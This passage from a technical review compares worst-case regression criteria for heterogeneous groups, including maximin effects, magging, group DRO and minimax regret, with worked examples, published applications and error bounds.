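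A baseline outside the hull changes the solution, but the new solution depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. Suppose a firm already uses the coefficients (3, 0) in the two-group example. The solution relative to that baseline is (1.8, 0.6), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. It improves on the firm's model by 1.8 in both groups, but its explained variance in group 2 is −1.2, so predicting zero would be better there. Zhang, Huang and Imai (2024), in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data*, object to the criterion because its result is sensitive to the baseline, and they prefer to minimize regret. Their objection is sound where the choice of baseline is arbitrary. A forecast of zero is a natural baseline for returns on an exchange rate, but much less so for a hospital that already has a risk score.

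### Choosing treatments by maximin projection

A doctor choosing between two treatments needs to know which is better for the patient, but often not by how much. Shi, Song and colleagues (2018) adapt the maximin idea to this problem in *Maximin-Projection Learning for Optimal Treatment Decision with Heterogeneous Individualized Treatment Effects*. In group g, the benefit of treatment 1 over treatment 0 for a patient with characteristics x is b_g′x + c, where c is the average benefit, which is the same in every group. They first standardize the characteristics to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, which makes Σ the identity matrix.

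If c is zero, the rule "give treatment 1 when β′x is positive" depends only on the direction of β, because doubling β doesn't change any decision. Shi and colleagues therefore fix the length of β at 1 and choose the direction, called the maximin projection, that maximizes the smallest inner product β′b_g over the groups. If the characteristics have a spherical distribution, meaning one that rotation doesn't change, the same β maximizes the smallest gain in mean outcome over giving everyone treatment 0. If the group vectors also have equal lengths, it maximizes the smallest percentage of correct decisions.

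Guo proves that the maximin projection is the minimum-norm point m divided by its length. Since m is a weighted average of the group vectors, the smallest β′b_g can't exceed β′m, which is at most the length of m when β has length 1. The vector m divided by its length attains this bound, because m′b_g ≥ m′m in every group. In the two-group example, the projection is (1.2, −0.6)/1.34 = (0.89, −0.45), and its inner product with each group vector is 1.34, the square root of 1.8.

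When c is not zero, the treatment rule also depends on the length of m. Shi and colleagues then give treatment 1 when β′x exceeds −c divided by the smallest inner product. That inner product is the length of m, so the rule gives treatment 1 when m′x + c is positive. It uses m as if it were the patient's own coefficient vector.

The equivalence holds only if m is not zero, so the projection doesn't avoid the collapse. With the third group at (−1, 0), the best vector of length 1 is about (0.32, −0.95), and its inner product with two of the groups is −0.32. Shi and colleagues also allow vectors shorter than 1, in which case the solution is zero and every patient gets the same treatment. They warn that when the best inner product is near zero, the estimate is unstable because its length can jump between 0 and 1.

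One illustration of the method uses four groups whose coefficient vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 15°, 70° and 90°. Each group is left out in turn, and the maximin and pooled rules are fitted to the other three and tested on it. The maximin rule wins every time. When the group at 90° is left out, for example, its gain is 0.23, against 0.18 for the pooled rule. But the angles favour the maximin rule, because the pooled direction leans towards the two training groups that lie close together, and the omitted group is always nearer the third. With training groups at 0°, 15° and 90°, the pooled rule would do better on a new group at 15°.

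Shi and colleagues also apply the method to 420 patients with inflammatory polyarthritis, in three groups by year of recruitment, to choose between methotrexate alone and methotrexate combined with other drugs. They again test on each group in turn. The outcome is the five-year change in a disability score, with higher values better. For two of the groups, the estimated mean outcomes under the maximin rule and the other rules differ by at most 0.01. For patients recruited from 1993 to 1996, the estimated mean outcome is −0.09 under the maximin rule, −0.19 under the pooled rule, and −0.22 under a rule from a random-effects analysis.

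The published coefficients suggest that the rule gained that advantage by giving almost everyone methotrexate alone, which is close to what a vanished model would have recommended. In that test, the earliest recruits have a much shorter coefficient vector, (0.05, 0.07), than the other training group, and it is also the minimum-norm point. Both entries have standard errors of 0.11, so the data hardly determine the vector's direction. Because this vector is short and the average benefit of the combinations is negative, the rule recommends a combination only if a patient's score is at least about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are roughly normal, this applies to about 1% of patients.

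## Minimising the largest error or the largest regret

The maximin criterion scores a model on each group by comparing it with a prediction of zero. Two other criteria also choose a single model by its worst group, but with different scores. Worst-case error uses the group's mean squared error, while worst-case regret uses the extra error from applying a shared model to the group instead of one fitted to that group alone.

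### The largest error

The worst-case error model is the β that minimizes the maximum over groups of

(b_g − β)′Σ(b_g − β) + σ_g²,

where σ_g² is the noise variance in group g. In machine learning this is the usual target of group DRO. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, means choosing a model by its worst expected loss over a stated set of data distributions. In group DRO, the set contains the training groups and all their mixtures. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses in the groups, so no mixture can be worse than the worst group, and the analyst only has to check the groups.

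*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied this setting, taken from earlier work including *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), to large neural networks. The analyst knows the group of each training example, but the model does not receive the group when it predicts. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. An ordinary network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Minimising the largest group loss and stopping training early raised the worst group's accuracy to 86.0% but lowered the average to 93.2%.

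Without early stopping, the gain on the bird photographs was smaller (76.9%), and there was no gain on a set of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the criterion had no large loss to reduce. A linear model with more predictors than observations would have the same problem.

Some research on fairness also favours minimising the worst-case error. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) argues for this over the more common requirement that a model have equal errors in all groups. A model can meet that requirement by predicting worse for an easy group without predicting better for a hard one. Diana, Gill and colleagues see no merit in this when most or all of the people concerned are disadvantaged, as in predicting which children are at risk at home.

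The two-group example illustrates their point if the noise variance in group 2 is 8 instead of 2. The worst-case error model is then (1, −1), with an error of 6 in group 1 and 8 in group 2. The best model with equal errors is (0.8, −1.4), and its error is 8.2 in both groups, so requiring equal errors makes both groups worse off. Diana and colleagues also give two reasons for not fitting a separate model to each group. The groups may overlap, as groups defined by race and by gender do, and in fields such as credit and insurance the law may forbid using these attributes as predictors.

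Their method allows a compromise with average performance. The analyst caps the error in any group at a level somewhat above the lowest achievable, then minimizes the average error subject to that cap. In the original example, the lowest achievable worst-case error is 2.8, and the average error is then also 2.8. Raising the cap to 3 lowers the average to 2.65. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, which calls the worst-case criterion "egalitarian", compromises between the two aims by raising each group's mean squared error to the power p/2 and minimizing the average over the groups. With p = 2, every group counts equally and the solution is (1.5, 0). With p = 4, it is about (1.45, −0.10), and as p grows it approaches the worst-case error model, (1.4, −0.2).

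### The largest regret

A group's regret is its mean squared error minus that of the best linear model for the group. The noise variance cancels, so the worst-case regret model is the β that minimizes the maximum over groups of

(b_g − β)′Σ(b_g − β).

Zhang and colleagues credit the idea of minimizing the largest regret to Leonard Savage's 1951 work in decision theory. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed it as an alternative to DRO and explained why with a small example. One group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The analyst must predict either 0.3 for everyone or 0.6 for everyone. In the first group, the error is 0.04 for a prediction of 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.6. In the second group, the errors are 0.29 and 0.26, and 0.25 of each is noise that no prediction can remove.

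Minimising the largest error selects 0.6, whose largest error is 0.26, over 0.3, whose largest error is 0.29. Compared with 0.3, predicting 0.6 lowers the error by 0.03 in the coin-flip group but raises it by 0.21 in the constant group. A prediction's regret in a group is its error minus the error of the better of the two predictions for that group. The largest regret is 0.21 for 0.6 and 0.03 for 0.3, so minimising the largest regret selects 0.3.

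Mo and colleagues describe the solution for linear regression geometrically. When Σ is the same in every group, the regret model is the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the group coefficients. Only the coefficients on the ellipsoid's surface affect the solution. In the two-group example, the ellipsoid is a circle. With a single predictor, the solution is midway between the smallest and largest slopes.

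Like the maximin model, the regret model is a weighted average of the group vectors, but the weights differ. The maximin weights minimise the length of the average vector, while the regret weights maximise the weighted variance of the group vectors around their average. The regret model therefore always puts weight on at least two groups, unless all the groups have the same coefficients.

Zhang and colleagues use regret to predict the effect of a treatment from trials at several sites. Regret cancels the noise, which is necessary here because worst-case error includes the variance of the individual effects around their predicted values. That variance is generally unknowable, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

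Meinshausen and Bühlmann use "regret" differently from later authors. They describe their maximin criterion as a form of "minimax regret" because they measure regret against a constant prediction of zero. They object to a rival criterion, which minimizes the largest "residual variance". Their definition of this variance leaves out the noise, so the criterion they object to minimizes what later authors call worst-case regret.

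### One constant apart

All three criteria start from the mean squared error in each group and subtract a constant, as Freni and colleagues set out. What remains is the squared distance between β and b_g plus an offset:

| Criterion | Constant subtracted from the group's error | Offset that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | nothing | σ_g² |
| Worst-case regret | error of the group's best model, σ_g² | 0 |
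| Maximin | mean squared outcome, b_g′Σb_g + σ_g² | −b_g′Σb_g |

The constant matters only when the criterion compares one group with another to find the worst.

With two groups, one formula covers all three solutions. Let D be the squared distance between b1 and b2, and let a1 and a2 be the offsets. The solution lies on the segment between b1 and b2, since moving off the segment at a right angle increases both distances. If group 1 has weight w, the squared distances to b1 and b2 are (1 − w)²D and w²D. Setting (1 − w)²D + a1 equal to w²D + a2 gives

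w = 1/2 + (a1 − a2)/(2D),

with w = 0 if this is negative and w = 1 if it exceeds 1. In the example, D is 5. The offsets for worst-case error are 1 and 2, so w is 0.4. For regret they are both 0, so w is 0.5. For maximin they are −5 and −2, so w is 0.2. Worst-case error thus leans towards the noisier group and maximin towards the group with the weaker relation, while regret leans towards neither.

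| Model | Coefficients | Error: group 1 | Error: group 2 | Explained variance: group 1 | Explained variance: group 2 | Regret: group 1 | Regret: group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | (1.75, 0.5) | 1.31 | 4.81 | 4.69 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 2.81 |
| Worst-case regret | (1.5, 0) | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case error | (1.4, −0.2) | 2.80 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
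| Maximin | (1.2, −0.6) | 4.20 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 0.20 |

The regret model has the same coefficients as the equal average of the two group fits, but only because there are two groups. Splitting group 1 into three identical hospitals changes the equal average but not the regret model.

The offsets also show when two criteria select the same model. Worst-case error and regret agree if the noise variance is the same in every group. Maximin and regret agree if the predictors can explain the same amount of variance in every group, and maximin and worst-case error agree if the variance of the outcome is the same in every group. An analyst can estimate these quantities for each group before choosing a criterion.

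### Noisy groups

Suppose the noise variance in group 2 rises from 2 to 6. The worst-case error model becomes (1, −1), which is group 2's own vector. Compared with the regret model (1.5, 0), it lowers the error in group 2 from 7.25 to 6 but raises the error in group 1 from 2.25 to 6, the same error as predicting zero. Mo and colleagues state that, in general, a group's own best model minimises the worst-case error when the group's noise variance is at least as large as that model's error in each of the other groups. Mo and colleagues, Agarwal and Zhang, and Freni and colleagues all consider this sensitivity to noise a drawback of using worst-case error.

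A defender of minimising the largest error can accept this result. People in group 2 are affected by all of their error, including the part that no model could remove, and even after the change they are no better off than people in group 1. If harm is worst where errors are largest, there is a case for reducing those errors first, even if this greatly increases the error in other groups.

This defence assumes that the measured error is the harm. If a hospital records its outcomes carelessly, its patients have large measured errors, though the predictions may serve them as well as anyone else. Minimising the largest error then makes predictions less accurate for the other hospitals because of one hospital's poor record-keeping. A similar problem arises when the outcome is an amount of money and one region is much richer than the rest, since the largest squared errors may occur there. In such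 cases, the objection from noise seems decisive.

Regret has a weakness of its own, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with a choice among three models. With a small number in their example set to 0.01, the errors are:

| Available model | Error in group A | Error in group B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Minimising the largest regret selects f2, although f3 more than halves the error in group B and adds only 0.01 in group A. Minimising the largest error selects f3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. The criteria disagree because of f1, which is perfect for group A and useless for group B. Neither criterion would select f1, but the regrets of the other two models in group A are measured against its error. Without f1, f2 would be the best model for group A, and the largest regrets would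 be 0.5 for f2 and 0.01 for f3, so minimising the largest regret would also select f3.

So the choice between two models can depend on a third that nobody would use. In ordinary linear regression every coefficient vector is a candidate, so this problem arises only if the analyst restricts the candidates. For instance, requiring all coefficients to be positive can change the best model for a group, and hence every model's regret in that group.

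Regret isn't entirely free of noise in practice either, because the analyst has to estimate the error of each group's best model. A least-squares fit with p predictors and n observations fits part of the noise, which lowers its average squared error by σ²p/n in expectation when the linear model is correct and the noise variance is σ². The estimated regret of any fixed β is then too large by the same amount in expectation. In a group with 50 observations, ten predictors and a noise variance of 2, the excess is 0.4, about a third of the worst-case regret in the example. A small, noisy group can therefore pull the estimated regret model towards its own fit. For a fixed β, worst-case error and explained variance don't have this bias, because the analyst can compute both as plain averages over the group.

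### Which baseline

Meinshausen and Bühlmann defend zero as the baseline partly by ruling out the alternatives, since the criterion returns any other single baseline that lies inside the convex hull. This argument does not apply to regret. It relies on shifting every group's coefficients by the same vector so that the baseline moves to zero, but regret has a different baseline b_g in each group, and no single shift can move them all to zero. Nor can one solution equal all the baselines when they differ. Minimising the largest shortfall from the groups' own models therefore remains a real problem whenever the groups differ.

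The two kinds of baseline are nevertheless linked. Suppose some vector c has the same regret in every group. Its error in each group is then σ_g² plus a number that is the same for all groups. Subtracting c's error from β's therefore ranks the candidates exactly as regret does, so the regret criterion is equivalent to the maximin criterion with c as the baseline. Mo and colleagues prove a related result for the weights. In the two-group example, (0, 0.75) has a regret of 4.06 in both groups, and the point of the hull closest to it is the regret model (1.5, 0). The zero vector does not meet the condition in this example, since its regret is 5 in group 1 and 2 in group 2.

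Mo and colleagues also object to zero because its meaning depends on how the analyst defines the outcome. Suppose two clinics predict a patient's weight after a year from the weight at the start, with both variables centred. The slopes are 0.6 in the first clinic and 0.9 in the second, so the maximin slope is 0.6, the first clinic's. If the outcome is instead the change in weight, the same data give slopes of −0.4 and −0.1. The maximin slope is then −0.1, the second clinic's, which is equivalent to a slope of 0.9 for the final weight. The regret model has a slope of 0.75 for the final weight and −0.25 for the change, and these give identical predictions of the final weight.

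Worst-case error and pooled least squares share this consistency, which statisticians call regression equivariance. A supporter of maximin could reply that the two analyses address different questions, because a prediction of zero assigns every patient the clinic's average final weight in the original analysis and the clinic's average change in the other. That is fair, but it means that an analyst who uses maximin has to choose the outcome so that a prediction of zero is a sensible fallback. This is easy for exchange-rate returns, but for the weights it is hard to see why the choice between final weight and change should decide which clinic's slope everyone gets.

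### Groups far from the others

The criteria also react very differently to a group whose coefficients are unlike the rest. The next table adds a third group to the original two, with coefficients of either (10, 10) or (−1, 0):

| Third group | Model | Coefficients | Explained variance: group 1 | Explained variance: group 2 | Explained variance: third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | Maximin | (1.2, −0.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
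| (10, 10) | Worst-case regret | (5.5, 4.5) | −19.5 | −48.5 | 149.5 |
| (−1, 0) | Maximin | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | Worst-case regret | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With the group at (10, 10), the hoop must reach from (1, −1) to (10, 10), so its centre moves to (5.5, 4.5). In both original groups, this model is far worse than no model. Minimising the worst-case error gives almost the same solution, about (5.48, 4.47) if the new group has a noise variance of 1. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard this as the main drawback of the rival to their criterion, since a very small share of unusual observations can change the solution drastically.

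Whether it is a drawback depends on what the new group is. If the group is a real hospital, the maximin model gives its patients much worse predictions to preserve a modest benefit for the others. If it is a batch of corrupted records, the regret model has made predictions much worse for two real groups to fit an error. Neither criterion distinguishes these cases, so the analyst needs to look at the outlying group before choosing.

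Zhang and colleagues let the user limit any site's share of the populations that the model has to serve. If the group at (10, 10) can make up at most a fifth of such a population, the regret model is (2.3, 0.9). It explains a variance of 4.9 in group 1 and −3.3 in group 2. The limit removes most of the damage, but group 2 would still be better off with no model.

With the group at (−1, 0), the maximin model predicts zero everywhere. Mo and colleagues consider such a model uninformative and count this as a point in favour of minimising regret. The regret model is not zero and has a regret of 2.5 in all three groups, but in two of them it does worse than predicting zero. It is still the regret-minimising choice because predicting zero would have a regret of 5 in group 1. A user who can decline to predict, such as a currency trader, would probably prefer the maximin model, while a hospital that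 must act on some prediction for every patient may prefer the regret model.

Mo and colleagues prove that the regret model's smallest explained variance is below the maximin guarantee by at most the worst-case regret. In the original example, the smallest explained variance must therefore be at least 1.8 − 1.25 = 0.55, and it is actually 0.75. With the group at (10, 10), the worst-case regret is 50.5, so the limit is too loose to be useful.

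### Comparisons on data

Each criterion has its own measure of success, so experiments can't settle which one is right, though they can show whether the choice makes much difference. In simulations by Mo and colleagues with 100 training groups, each of four methods (pooled least squares and the three worst-case criteria) was best or nearly best on the measure it optimizes.

The choice of method made very little difference in one large application. Mo and colleagues predicted the time from a kidney transplant to failure of the kidney or death, using 41,799 patients from 100 US transplant centres. They held back 100 patients per centre for testing and compared the largest regret in any centre. All four methods did about equally well, with pooled least squares slightly ahead. Their results differed clearly only after the researchers altered the records of the centre with the largest residuals.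 Adding noise to that centre's outcomes hurt the worst-case error model most, while changing the centre's coefficients hurt the pooled and maximin models. These tests confirm what the formulas imply, but the results on the unaltered data give no reason to abandon pooling.

The choice mattered much more when Zhang and colleagues studied four experiments that gave poor households better access to small loans. The average estimated effect on profits was $0.18 in Mongolia, $27 in Mexico, $54 in Bosnia and $104 in Morocco. With zero as the baseline, the solution put nearly all its weight on Mongolia and so predicted almost no effect anywhere. The regret solution divided its weight between the two extremes, Mongolia and Morocco.

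The researchers then constructed 12 target populations by mixing the sites in different proportions. The regret model had the smallest error in eight of them, the pooled model in three, and the model with the zero baseline in one, where Mongolia supplied five-eighths of the population. The regret model's largest root mean squared error was about $26, compared with $33 for the pooled model and $74 for the one with the zero baseline. The test favoured the regret model in two ways. Error was measured as the distance from the effects in the target population, which is what regret measures, and the researchers assumed that those effects were weighted averages of the same site models that the methods combine. Still, the gap between $26 and $74 shows how much a single site with almost no effect can increase the error for the others when the baseline is zero.

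## How the data are divided into groups

All the worst-case criteria are defined for a fixed set of groups, but dividing the same data differently can produce a different model. If the predictors have the same second-moment matrix Σ everywhere, merging two groups replaces their coefficient vectors with a weighted average of the two. The convex hull of the groups' coefficient vectors therefore shrinks or stays the same when groups are merged, and grows or stays the same when a group is split.

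Suppose group 1 of the two-group example consists of two equally large wards with coefficients (4, 3) and (0, −1), which average to (2, 1). If the wards are treated as separate groups, the maximin model moves from (1.2, −0.6) to (0.5, −0.5), and the guaranteed explained variance falls from 1.8 to 0.5. The old guarantee held for group 1 as a whole but not for the second ward, where the old model's explained variance is −0.6. A finer division protects more people but leaves fewer observations in each group for estimation.

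### Known groups

When the data come with labels such as the hospital or the year, these can define the groups. Meinshausen and Bühlmann then maximize the smallest explained variance across groups in the sample, subject to a limit κ on the sum of the absolute coefficients. This l1 constraint keeps the problem manageable when there are many predictors. Their theory requires κ to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute true coefficients in every group. They suggest setting the strength of such a constraint by holding back some observations from each group and maximizing the smallest explained variance on those.

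The estimated model falls short of the best possible guarantee by at most 6Dκ² + 4κE, where D is the largest error in any entry of any group's sample version of Σ, and E is the largest average product, in absolute value, of a predictor and the noise in any group. The explained variance 2β′Σb − β′Σβ contains β′Σb twice and β′Σβ once, and an error of D in the entries of Σ shifts each of these three products by at most Dκ². The noise adds at most 2κE, so the sample value is within 3Dκ² + 2κE of the true value for every permitted β in every group. The bound on the shortfall is twice this amount because the sample value may be too high for the chosen model and too low for the best one.

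Suppose that G groups have n/G observations each, that the p predictors lie between −1 and 1, and that the noise is normal with variance σ². Standard inequalities for averages then limit D and E, and with probability at least 1 − 2α the shortfall is at most

6κ² √(2 log(2p²G/α) / (n/G)) + 4κσ √(2 log(2pG/α) / (n/G)).

This is Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound up to small constants. Its main term is of the order κ² √(log(p²G)/(n/G)). The factor κ² appears because explained variance is quadratic in the coefficients. The quantity p²G is the number of matrix entries that must all be accurate at once, p² in each group. Because it appears only inside a logarithm, extra predictors increase the bound only slightly.

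The number of groups matters much more through n/G. Only a group's own observations show how well a model does in that group. Estimation errors partly cancel in an average over groups but not in a minimum, where one badly estimated group can determine the result. The effective sample size is therefore that of a single group, or of the smallest group if the sizes differ. However, the bound doesn't grow with the differences between the groups' coefficients as long as κ stays the same, whereas these differences act as extra noise in estimating the pooled coefficients.

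With a million observations in ten groups, 100 predictors, κ = 2, σ = 1 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.53. With 1,000 groups it is 6.2, which is useless because no model that meets these conditions can explain a variance of more than 4. The bound shows how the error scales, but it is much too loose to predict the error's size.

Magging fits each group separately, then averages the fits, using the weights that minimize the mean square of the average's predictions. Bühlmann and Meinshausen give a separate bound for this method. Its squared distance from the maximin model is at most 6η1 + 4η2κ², where η1 is the largest squared error of any group's fit, measured with Σ, and η2 is the largest error in any entry of the groups' sample versions of Σ.

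But the proof omits a cross term, and the limit can fail. Suppose Σ is the identity matrix, known exactly, and the true group vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), so the maximin model is (1, 0). If the first group's fit is (0.97, 0.1) and the second group's is exact, magging returns (0.97, 0.1). Its squared distance from (1, 0) is 0.0109, about twice the published limit of 0.0054. With the missing term restored, the limit shrinks in proportion to the square root of η1, not η1 itself. The model still becomes accurate as the fits in every group improve, but more slowly than the published theorem implies.

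### Consecutive blocks

When the relation changes at unknown times, both papers cut the record into consecutive blocks of equal length and treat each block as a group. If a block contains observations with different coefficients, its best linear model is their average, which lies in the convex hull of the true coefficients. The hull of the block models therefore never extends beyond the true one, but it may be too small to contain the maximin model.

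Meinshausen and Bühlmann's "Pareto condition" rules this out. It requires some groups to be pure, meaning that all observations in the group have the same coefficients. The coefficient vectors of the pure groups must include a set that has the same maximin model as the full data. The other groups may be mixed.

Take the jump process from the first section, in which each observation keeps its predecessor's coefficients with probability 1 − δ and otherwise gets a fresh draw from J values. Cut n observations into blocks of k each. A pure block for every value is certainly enough. Any 2k consecutive observations contain a whole block, so a value gets a pure block if no fresh draw occurs for 2k observations after its first appearance. This fails with probability at most 2kδ. The value might also fail to appear among the first n − 2k observations, which has a probability of at most exp(−δ(n − 2k)/J).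 Adding these probabilities over the J values, and allowing each kind of failure a total of γ/2, gives two conditions:

k ≤ γ/(4δJ) and δ(n − 2k)/J ≥ log(2J/γ).

Together they ensure the Pareto condition with probability at least 1 − γ. (The published second condition has the reciprocal of the logarithm, apparently a misprint.)

The first condition is very strict because the argument counts only the first appearance of each value. With δ = 0.001, three values and γ = 0.05, the condition allows blocks of only four observations, although fresh draws are 1,000 observations apart on average.

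A sharper calculation also uses later appearances. Group the blocks into neighbouring pairs. The second block of a pair is pure with a given value if the last fresh draw in the first block produced that value and the second block has no fresh draw. This has probability r(1 − r)/J, where r = (1 − δ)^k, and the pairs are independent. For blocks of 500, the probability is about 0.08, so 50 pairs, or 50,000 observations, are enough for a pure block of each value with 95% probability. For blocks of 5,000, the same calculation gives about 18 million observations, because so few blocks have no fresh draw.

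When coefficients drift smoothly, every block mixes observations with different coefficients, but the blocks may still be enough to find the maximin model. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example with coefficients (1, η), suppose η falls steadily from 6 to −4. Two blocks have average coefficients (1, 3.5) and (1, −1.5), and the segment between them contains the maximin model (1, 0). A maximin model at the edge of the range is harder to find. If a single slope falls steadily from 2 to 1, the maximin slope is 1, but the last of G blocks has an average slope of 1 + 1/(2G), which is 1.17 with three blocks and 1.05 with ten. More blocks reduce this bias but increase the sampling error. With 10,000 observations, a predictor of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the expected squared error of the last block's slope estimate is smallest with about 17 blocks.

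If the changes are abrupt, an analyst could estimate when they happened and divide the data at those times. The resulting groups should mix different relations less than equal blocks do. *Inferring Change Points in Regression via Sample Weighting*, a 2026 paper, covers regressions that change at unknown times and requires only an upper limit on the number of stretches between changes. Neither way of dividing the data helps with variation that recurs within every block. If a relation differs between weekdays and weekends, for example, blocks of several months all contain the same mixture, so the maximin model is the same as the model fitted to the pooled data.

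### The exchange-rate study

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's main example of consecutive blocks is the exchange-rate forecast described earlier, in which the maximin model, unlike the pooled model, performed steadily on the final third of the record. Each of the three training blocks had at least about 170,000 observations, and the maximin fit used no penalty on the coefficients.

The steadiness during training follows partly from the method, since the maximin fit is chosen to improve performance on the worst of the three blocks. The final third is the real test, but the study gives no results for other numbers of blocks and doesn't compare the method with a simple alternative, such as least squares fitted to the latest training block alone. That fit would also have ignored the early months, and might have forecast the final third just as well.

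Each of the three blocks covers about two years, so it is also unlikely to contain only one regime. If the relation between the markets changed within a year, or between morning and afternoon trading, each block averaged over those changes. The study is evidence that a crude division can work, but it can't show that the blocks matched the true regimes.

### Random subsamples

If the observations have no labels and no natural order, Meinshausen and Bühlmann draw the groups at random. Each group contains k distinct observations, but groups may overlap. The analyst can therefore choose k and the number of groups separately, and k replaces n/G in the error bound.

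They justify this for contaminated data, in which a share 1 − ε of the observations has coefficients b* and the rest have others. Assume that the outlying vectors satisfy the half-space condition from the section on maximin, so that b* is the maximin model. One pure group is then enough. In a large data set, a random group of k observations is pure with probability (1 − ε)^k, and the probability that none of G groups is pure is (1 − (1 − ε)^k)^G. For this to be at most γ, the analyst needs

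G ≥ log γ / log(1 − (1 − ε)^k).

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. (The published formula lacks a minus sign.) With 1% contamination and 95% assurance of a pure group, the numbers are:

| Observations per group | Chance that a group is pure | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 7 |
| 500 | 0.66% | 455 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | about 69,400 |

Larger groups give more precise fits, but the number of groups needed soon becomes impractical.

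Random groups can fail to recover the maximin model when the outliers violate the half-space condition. Suppose the slope is 1 for 99% of the observations and −1 for the rest. Zero is then in the hull, so the true maximin slope is 0. But a random group of 100 with three outliers has an average slope of 0.94, and the estimated slope will be close to that. Many users would still prefer this estimate to the maximin model.

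Random subsampling is less suitable when the minority is a real group. In the two-group example, group 1 supplies three-quarters of the observations, but recovering the maximin model requires a mixture in which it supplies only a fifth. Among ten random groups of 100 observations each, the lowest share of group 1 would typically be about 68%. Even with perfect fits, the resulting model would have an explained variance of about −0.3 in group 2, which is better than the pooled model's −0.81 but still worse than using no model. With 1,000 such groups, the lowest share would be about 61%. A random group of ten observations would have a share of a fifth or less only about once in 2,400 draws, and fits to ten observations are very noisy. Random subsampling therefore suits data with a large, uniform majority and a few outliers, but it can't be relied on to protect an unrecorded minority.

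### Groups that are too large or too small

Mixing and noise shift the estimate in opposite directions. Large mixed groups all have nearly the same average coefficients, so their hull shrinks towards the pooled model and the estimated guarantee is too high. A single group containing all the data gives exactly pooled least squares. Small groups have noisy fits that scatter around the true vectors, which enlarges the hull and tends to bring its closest point nearer to zero.

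The second problem was severe in a study of brain recordings. In *Soft Maximin Aggregation of Heterogeneous Array Data*, Lund, Mogensen and Hansen (2018) looked for a common response to a visual stimulus in 275 recordings from 13 ferrets. They treated each recording as a group and fitted 19,600 coefficients to it. A plain average of the fits showed a clear response when the stimulus began and ended. Magging produced mostly noise for the preprocessed recordings and only a weak signal at one location for the raw ones.

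Noise may not be the whole explanation. The paper shows three recordings, and only one has a clear response. If some trials truly had no response, a model close to zero is the correct maximin answer, and the failure comes from looking for an effect common to every trial.

Lund and colleagues replace the minimum over groups with a soft minimum,

−(1/ζ) log Σ_g exp(−ζV_g),

where V_g is the explained variance in group g and ζ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. Groups with low explained variance get the most weight, but the others keep some. As ζ grows, the solution approaches the maximin model, and as ζ approaches zero, it approaches the model with the best average over groups. In the two-group example, ζ = 1 gives about (1.29, −0.42), which explains 2.48 in group 1 and 1.58 in group 2, against 1.8 in both for the maximin model.

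On the ferret data, soft maximin recovered a response similar to the average's but smaller and more localized. Soft maximin isn't always better, though. In a simulation with 50 groups in one dimension, magging had a somewhat smaller error. Soft maximin reduces the influence of a single noisy group, but it gives up the strict guarantee and adds a parameter to choose.

### Choosing the number of groups

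Meinshausen and Bühlmann choose the number of groups, G, by cross-validation. They demonstrate this on 3,000 company reports in date order. They split the reports at random into two halves, cut the first half into G consecutive blocks, and fit the maximin model to those blocks. They then cut the second half into five consecutive blocks of 300 reports and record the model's explained variance on the block where it is smallest. They repeat this over 100 random splits and select the G for which this smallest explained variance is highest on average.

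Using more test blocks could expose finer changes, but the minimum over many small blocks would mostly reflect noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the result insensitive to the number of test blocks, and choosing G by cross-validation performed much like fixing it at three.

Cross-validation can select a useful number of groups only if the test groups differ in composition. When the data have no order, the test groups are also drawn at random, and random groups of a few hundred observations all have nearly the same composition. The smallest explained variance among them is then close to the overall average, which the pooled model maximizes. In the two-group example, cross-validation would therefore favour putting all the data in a single group, which gives the pooled model, however badly that model predicted group 2.

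For a related worst-case method, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) recommend deliberately making the validation sets differ, for example by sorting observations by their outcome or loss (*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*). This keeps the sets from being nearly identical, although the observations in a high-loss set may have little in common except large random errors.

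### Doing without groups

Group labels are often missing, sometimes for legal reasons. US lenders, for example, may not ask loan applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Much of the recent work still depends on labels. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* starts from given groups, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs a label for every training and validation example, which analysts may have to add by hand. *Robust linear regression under latent group heterogeneity* (2026) allows for hidden groups, but its model lets only the intercept and the noise variance differ between groups, not the slopes.

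One alternative is to protect every subpopulation above a certain size. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The broader one counts any subset of the observations as a subpopulation. If the minimum share is a quarter, it minimizes the average of the largest quarter of the losses. Duchi and colleagues consider this too conservative, because an observation can have a large loss through noise alone. In the two-group example with normal predictors and noise, slightly over half of the largest quarter of the pooled model's losses would come from group 1, even though the model predicts well for that group.

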